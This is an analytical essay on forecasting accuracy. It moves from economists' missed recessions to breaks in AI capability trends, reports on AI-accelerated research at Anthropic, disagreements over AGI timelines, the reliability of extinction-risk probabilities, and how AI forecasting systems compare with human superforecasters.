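Recessions provide a much larger sample of turning points than technology does. *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts?* (Loungani, 2001) examined economists' average growth forecasts in 63 countries. Of 60 recessions in the 1990s, those forecasts predicted only two a year ahead, and they were still missing about two-thirds by April of the recession year.

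The record did not improve much. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covered the same number of countries from 1992 to 2014 and counted 153 recessions. Economists' average forecast had predicted five of them by April of the year before each began. Government and international agencies did no better than private forecasters.

Those numbers sound worse than they are. Recessions occurred in only about one in nine of the country-years, and an economist who puts the risk of a recession at 30% should still forecast growth. For example, a 30% chance that output falls by 3% and a 70% chance that it grows by 3% give an average forecast of 1.2% growth. Such an economist would miss every recession of this kind even if the 30% estimate was correct each time.

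Economists' slowness to change their forecasts is harder to excuse. An and colleagues found that economists usually knew a recession year would be worse than normal but greatly underestimated how bad until the year was almost over. They revised their forecasts in small steps, mostly in the same direction. If someone can predict that next month's forecast will be lower, this month's forecast is already too high. Economists also missed strong booms, which suggests they were generally reluctant to react to news, not just optimistic.

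Recognising a turning point takes time even in hindsight. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. It waits to avoid having to correct itself, but businesses had to make decisions for a year without its judgement.

### Faster AI progress since 2024

AI has had at least one recent break of this kind. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a later version of Ho and colleagues' scale. Between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 models set a new record on the index. The best-fitting line through these records bends in April 2024, when progress rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

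The date and size of the change are uncertain. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, 90% of the estimated dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and 90% of the estimated speed-ups fell between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold. That range of dates ends just before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers). Reasoning models could still be the cause, because Epoch AI required the old and new trend lines to meet. If progress jumped and then sped up, the fitted line would have to bend before the jump.

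A later analysis supports that explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress, then tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best description was one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, with the second line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a single growth rate. All three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, and they cover many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

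METR's original March 2025 report on time horizons mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, that suggestion rested on only six data points, and results from later models confirmed it. The first published hint therefore came about a year after Epoch AI's estimated date for the speed-up, and good evidence took longer.

In principle, recognition could be faster. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and usually detected it within two to three months. However, their method also produced false alarms in 38% of simulations with no speed-up. If 10% of periods contain a real speed-up and the method detects all of them, only about 23% of its alarms are correct. On actual data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in 2024, just short of the twofold change they required for a detection.

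The delay did little harm to short-range forecasts. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, and the resulting forecast for the following year was only slightly too low. The same difference in growth rate would produce a much larger error over five years.

### Splitting the difference

Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible response to six data points. If METR's time horizon started at one hour, after 28 months it would reach 16 hours by doubling every seven months, as it did before 2024, or 128 hours by doubling every four. A forecast of 45 hours would have a log error of about 1 in either case, while a forecast based on the wrong trend would have an error of about 2.

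But a middle forecast needs a range wide enough to include both trends. The outcome fell within the range, or was on course to, in only three of Todd's five formal forecasts. The other two forecasts were much too low. By the end of 2025, Todd had switched to the faster trend.

The experts on the LEAP panel were slower to recognise the faster trend. Their forecast in spring 2026 implied that the time horizon would double every seven months for the rest of the year, which was the pace before 2024. Doubling every four months would have taken it from 1.5 hours to about six by December. The comparison is not exact, because the four-month figure describes tasks that AI completes half the time, while LEAP asked about 80% success. Still, evidence of the faster trend had been public for months, and the experts seem to have given it very little weight.

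### A second speed-up?

In spring 2026, there were signs that progress had sped up again. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Anthropic's Mythos model looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the index, but by outside estimates it was on trend on Epoch AI's version. The apparent jump might have been a fluke, or it might have come from an unusually large increase in computing power, which Anthropic could not repeat at the same rate. AI might also have been learning more general skills, or already speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd thought the first two explanations most likely but concluded it was too early to tell.

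He also said in advance what evidence would help settle the question. If Mythos was as far ahead as Anthropic's index implied, its time horizon at 80% success should be about six hours. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, which suggested a smaller jump. But revenue, another of his indicators, kept growing faster than in 2025. An observer could reasonably have remained undecided.

METR gave a much stronger answer in its November 2026 assessment. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research. The baseline already includes most of the faster period that began in 2024, so this would be a second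 acceleration.

The public evidence is thinner than that conclusion suggests. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and argued that the data fit a one-off jump with Mythos followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. The distinction would matter for forecasts because a jump raises every later value by the same amount, while a faster rate keeps widening the gap.

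METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment.

Even people with inside access may have been late to recognise the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. The longest task in METR's benchmark takes a person 30 hours, and Todd estimated that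 Mythos could complete 40-hour tasks half the time, which is beyond the benchmark's range.

### Did forecasters move their dates too slowly?

Surveyed AI researchers seem to have reacted late and then all at once. The first large language models appeared between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, yet the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines that can do every task moved by only a year. After ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier in a single round. Grace and colleagues report that the date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027 in the same round, and was still later than in the 2016 survey.

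The title of the next survey, AI Impacts' 2024 *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, includes the words "sooner than we thought", which suggests that expected dates continued to move earlier. But expectations for mathematics may have moved later. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to solve problems like the Millennium Prize Problems in 27 years, or about 2050, while the December 2024 median was about 2054. The four-year shift could be an artefact, because the two figures may come from different ways of combining answers.

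LEAP's experts have changed their minds only slightly. In spring 2026, 74% of the experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier rated AI's expected impact by 2040 within one level of their original answer. Another 15% had raised their rating by more than one level, and 11% had lowered it by more than one level. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not happen, the date by which it has a 50% chance of happening is closer to 2057.

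Individual forecasters who specialise in AI have revised their dates more often and in both directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked 15 forecasts, mostly by individual researchers. Most dates moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several then moved later during 2025, and only Todd's moved earlier. Every forecaster who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. They were all reacting to the same news, so moving together does not prove that they were following one another. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next update, as FutureSearch's writer admitted feeling able to do, should make at least part of that update now.

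The fastest revision came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 AI would be good enough at research for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers. Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. METR's figures implied that AI was already speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario.

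Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a good argument for such a large change. Cotra calculates that if better research alone doubles the pace of progress, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Some progress comes from adding computing power, so methods would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and the computing power for experiments matter equally, speeding up those improvements by some factor requires speeding up researchers by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten. If better AI increases it further, progress could keep accelerating.

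Evidence about the cause of a speed-up can therefore justify moving a date further than the speed-up alone would. But any error in METR's estimate leads to a larger error in the result. If progress in methods is only 1.4 times as fast, the same rule gives a twofold speed-up for researchers instead of a four- to ninefold one. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold benefit, which fits Cotra's figure, but Todd notes that programmers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

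The AI Futures forecasters had reason to move their dates substantially, because they had considered such a speed-up very unlikely so soon. Whether they moved them too far depends largely on evidence that isn't public. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. LEAP's time-horizon forecast is the clearest case of updating too slowly, because its forecasters gave little weight to a trend that anyone could check.

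### After: catching up with the new trend

After a trend breaks, a forecaster can restore some accuracy by restarting the forecast from the latest value. If a technology is already twice as good as the old trend predicted, the forecaster has no reason to expect it to fall back to the old line. Restarting corrects the forecast's level but not its growth rate, as happened with the IEA's solar projections.

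Correcting the growth rate means giving recent data more weight. One common rule updates the estimate every year:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest change − old estimate)

If λ is 0.2, about a third of the original error in the growth rate remains five years after a break. If λ is 0.5, only 3% remains, but the estimate also reacts more to random shocks. The table shows the typical error of a ten-year forecast under each rule when shocks accumulate, as a multiple of one year's noise.

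| Situation | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Five years after a small break (half the yearly noise) | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Five years after a large break (3.5 times the yearly noise) | 12.4 | 6.7 |

The fast rule is much better than the slow rule after a large break, but its errors are over 40% larger when nothing has changed. It is worse even after the small break, because adapting to the change reduces its errors by less than reacting to noise increases them. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts, which suggests that the slow rule suits most of the technologies they studied.

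Recent AI progress gives more reason to use a fast rule, since it has included at least one large break since 2024 and possibly two. But a short burst can look just like a lasting change while it is under way. The plunge in DNA sequencing costs did, and the fast rule would have given that burst the most weight just as it ended.

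## What should a forecaster of AI timelines and effects do with this record?

A forecaster who cannot tell a short burst from a lasting change can allow for both by including a probability that the trend will break, in either direction, before the target date.

### Adding breaks to a forecast

Suppose an AI milestone requires some capability to double six more times, and it has been doubling every six months. Extending the trend puts the milestone 36 months away. Now add a 20% chance each year that the doubling time will halve to three months and stay there. If that happens after s months, the total wait in months is

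s + 3 × (6 − s/6) = 18 + s/2

The break has a 10% chance of coming within 5.7 months, so the forecast's 10th percentile is about 21 months. The median is still 36 months, because the chance of no break in those three years is 0.8³, or 51%.

Progress can also slow down. Suppose there is also a 20% yearly chance that the doubling time will lengthen to 12 months, and that only the first change counts. Within six months, there is then a 10% chance of a speed-up and a 10% chance of a slowdown. If either happens at six months, five doublings remain. Including the first six months, the total is 21 months if each remaining doubling takes three months after a speed-up, or 66 months if each takes 12 after a slowdown.

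| Yearly chance of each change | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 36 months | 36 months |
| 5% | 31 | 36 | 46 |
| 20% | 21 | 36 | 66 |
| 50% | 19 | 36 | 70 |

Possible breaks make the forecast much wider, but even the last row still rules out the next 18 months. The width also depends on how large the breaks could be. If a slowdown meant a complete halt, the 20% row would have no 90th percentile, because there would be a 37% chance of never reaching the milestone.

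Changes of this size happen, as when the doubling time of METR's time horizons nearly halved around 2024. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a large share of computing budgets.

The yearly chance of a break is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's index showed one break in four years, which is compatible with rates from about one a year to one every forty years. Forecasters should therefore try several values, as in the table.

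Forecasters also need to allow for uncertainty about how capable AI must be to have the effect they are predicting. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one. That removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated pace, without any change in the trend.

### When progress causes the break

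The example assumes that a break is equally likely every year, however capable AI becomes. If AI speeds up AI research, the rate of progress will depend on how capable AI has already become.

Suppose one forecaster expects better AI to make each doubling take 10% less time than the one before, while another expects each to take 10% longer because ideas get harder to find. If the first doubling takes six months, the first forecaster expects six doublings to take 28 months and twelve to take 43. The second forecaster expects 46 and 128 months. After one doubling, both have seen the same data, and their predictions for the second doubling differ by only about five weeks. But their forecasts differ by a year and a half for six doublings and by seven years for twelve. Feedback therefore makes it especially hard to forecast what happens after AI can do research.

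Some economic models predict that automation could compress many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that something like this will probably happen soon. AI has become very good at well-defined mathematical problems, and Patel thinks AI research consists largely of similar problems, where researchers can try many ideas and measure which ones work. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

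Such figures show that AI is doing more of the work, but not how much faster the whole project moves. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, one commenter worked through the case in which research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding takes half of researchers' time, even free and instant coding can only double their output. A tenfold improvement in coding gives

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8

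times the output. This limit would disappear if AI could do the other half too, so the important question is which tasks will still need people.

Another objection is that researchers must first find measures worth improving and data to train on. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good general measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he helped fund, in which better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) since 2019 than better model designs did. The data improvements came mainly from filtering data and generating artificial data, which AI researchers already do without outside experts. This answer is reasonable for pre-training but less convincing for abilities such as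 managing people, where a measure that is easy to improve may not be the one that matters.

### How much can past technologies tell us?

The best argument for using past technologies is that they show how large forecast errors usually are. Feedback, where a technology helps to improve itself, is not entirely new either. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, yet the doubling time for transistor counts lengthened from one year to two and then to roughly three. The counterargument is that people still did much of that work, and if AI could do all of it, the research workforce could grow as fast as the supply of computing power.

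*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, says that historical analogies are of limited value because AGI is unprecedented, but that if AI progress stagnated, studies of past technologies, such as Farmer and Lafond's, would become more relevant than methods designed for AGI. This distinction is sensible because the historical record is a better guide to slowdowns, costs and adoption than to what happens if AI takes over AI research.

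Models designed to forecast AI do not yet have a good record. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. Suppose someone had been 90% confident in that model and 10% in a looser one that implied a 40% chance of the same result. If METR's figures are right, that person should now trust the looser model slightly more than the first.

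### Why do current forecasts disagree?

The table compares forecasts from 2026. Some of the gaps come from differences in what people are forecasting.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May | Same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, 10 November | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
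| Patel, 13 November | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, 27 November | An intelligence explosion makes AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, 27 November | Same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, 27 November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a detailed definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The experts gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, so the overall chance by 2039 is roughly 20%.

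The AI Futures Project is much more confident about a much earlier date, even though its milestone is more demanding in one respect, since it requires AI to be better than top human experts. LEAP's requirements about cost, public availability and the panel's agreement could delay its date by a few years, but the gap is more than a decade. LEAP's survey also came before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The rest of the gap probably comes from different views of how AI progress works.

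In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, attributes his disagreement with Kokotajlo mainly to their different views on a "software-only singularity", in which AI finds ever better ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and data, and each improvement helps it find the next. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to conclude that this is likely within three years. Kokotajlo thinks that AI will probably take over AI research in 2027 and that progress will then accelerate.

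Erdil's forecasts resemble the worked example, with a possible early break and a long tail. Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation. If an explosion would also bring full automation, these forecasts imply about a 38% chance of automation by 2040 in futures without an early explosion. Quoting only the median would hide the substantial chance Erdil gives to a much earlier date.

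What happens by 2029 will not settle whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is the better forecaster. If we treat Kokotajlo's forecast as 50%, an explosion would be 2.5 times as likely on his view as on Erdil's, and no explosion would be 1.6 times as likely on Erdil's view as on his. Their predictions for 2027 will provide evidence sooner. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

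Agreement between methods can also mislead. Lifland and colleagues extended several trends and got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for an AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers. Their full model gave February 2027, after they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. These methods all rely heavily on data about a single company, Anthropic, so they are not independent. Discarding the futures that did not match is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but the forecast then depends on the small part of the model that happened to allow for such a surprising estimate.

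### Are probabilities of catastrophe reliable enough to use?

We will eventually learn who was right about dates, but waiting is much less useful for judging forecasts of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on such forecasts.

They say a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a personal record of accuracy. Insurers have records of millions of car accidents. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Forecasters have no comparable records or theory for losing control of a superintelligent AI, so they must rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction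 from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that we cannot use forecasters' good records on other questions to decide whose small probabilities to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, each must make about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting a better Brier score.

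That number is so large mainly because one forecaster may happen to get easier questions. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. If every event had a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. Scoring can therefore reveal exaggerated small risks when there are many similar events. The main problem with scoring extinction forecasts is the lack of similar events.

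Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and some scoring rules penalize underestimates of rare events much more than overestimates. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives zero probability to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that numbers are still clearer than phrases such as "very unlikely", which readers interpret differently. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, also values numbers for tracking changes in opinion. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, while newspapers and politicians gave conflicting signals.

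An unintended mistake in one of Hickman's examples gives another reason to state forecasts in numbers. Someone puts extinction risk from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after a major AI cyberattack, which they think has a 1% chance of happening. Those figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already makes the total at least one in 100,000. Anyone can find that mistake by checking the arithmetic, which would be impossible if the forecast were in words.

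Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government should not base a costly policy on a single extinction estimate. But unreliable estimates are not evidence that the risk is low. As Hickman points out, Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast when they say that restricting AI could increase the risk. Their objection is also weaker for forecasts of capabilities, because people can score those and compare them with trends.

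### Acting on a date, a range or neither

Suppose a government needs 24 months to set up an inspection system, and the 20% row of the worked example describes when it will need one. If officials treat the median of 36 months as a fixed date, they will start in month 12 and face a 37% chance that the milestone arrives before they are ready. If they use the full range and start now, the chance falls to 18%. Starting a year early is worthwhile if it costs less than about a fifth of the harm from being unprepared.

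Waiting for a speed-up before starting would not work, because in this example a speed-up leaves at most 18 months and the system takes longer than that to build.

Officials could instead do most of the work in advance, so that the last stage takes only six months. If they also need six months to recognise a speed-up, they can respond in time to any that comes in the first year. If they start the last stage by month 18 even without seeing a speed-up, they will be ready for later ones too. In this simple example, they are always ready without having to know the date. But real officials might take longer to recognise a speed-up, since the first published hint of the 2024 speed-up came about a year after it began.

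*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise recommends that governments prepare for several AI futures without first agreeing on how probable each one is, as military planners do for a war over Taiwan. It suggests basing each decision on the relevant evidence, so that safety rules respond to capabilities and job programmes respond to the labour market. This would limit the damage from errors in forecasting AI's effects, which can be larger than errors in forecasting its capabilities.

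The report proposes reconsidering assumptions about long timelines if AI can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26% figure measures something slightly different, but its rise within six months suggests that officials should agree on their response before AI reaches such a threshold.

Independent testing and better security could be useful on almost any timeline, but the case for pausing AI development depends on timing. A pause would sacrifice a lot if powerful AI were decades away and could be vital if it were months away. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow development now, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Deciding between these positions requires a forecast that gives probabilities over a range of dates, along with a view of how much risk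 is acceptable.

### Can AI make these forecasts?

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. But the human answers dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions.

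Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected to that comparison in *Not So Fast*. The 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating usually make them more accurate. It also noted that one earlier AI model's forecasts almost perfectly matched the market prices it was shown. Copying a good market can produce accurate forecasts, but many long-range technology questions have no such market.

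A competition against current human forecasters avoids the problem of old answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, a difference easily explained by chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also concluded that AI was close to the best human forecasters, reversing a judgment from the year before. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.)

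These results provide little evidence about conditional questions, such as how a new law would affect the chance of an AI disaster. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

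Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what a policy does. Suppose the future is equally likely to be dangerous or calm. In the dangerous case, a safety law has an 80% chance of passing and cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%. In the calm case, it has a 20% chance of passing and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. Disaster happens 8.2% of the time when the law passes and 5.6% when it does not, although the law halves the risk in both the dangerous and calm cases. The law looks harmful because it is more likely to pass when danger is high.

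AI could help by forecasting more combinations of circumstances than people have time to consider. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing this with the strategy game *Freeciv*. The game is much simpler than the world, but researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with history.

AI forecasters, like human ones, have also had difficulty predicting AI. According to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance in summer 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI solved one within months. For now, AI forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions is a good reason to consult them about next month's events, but a weak reason to prefer their dates for AGI. Researchers could test long-range accuracy without waiting decades by training a model only on text written before 1990, asking it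 about technology in 2010 and scoring its answers. The test would be valid only if no later information had slipped into the training data.
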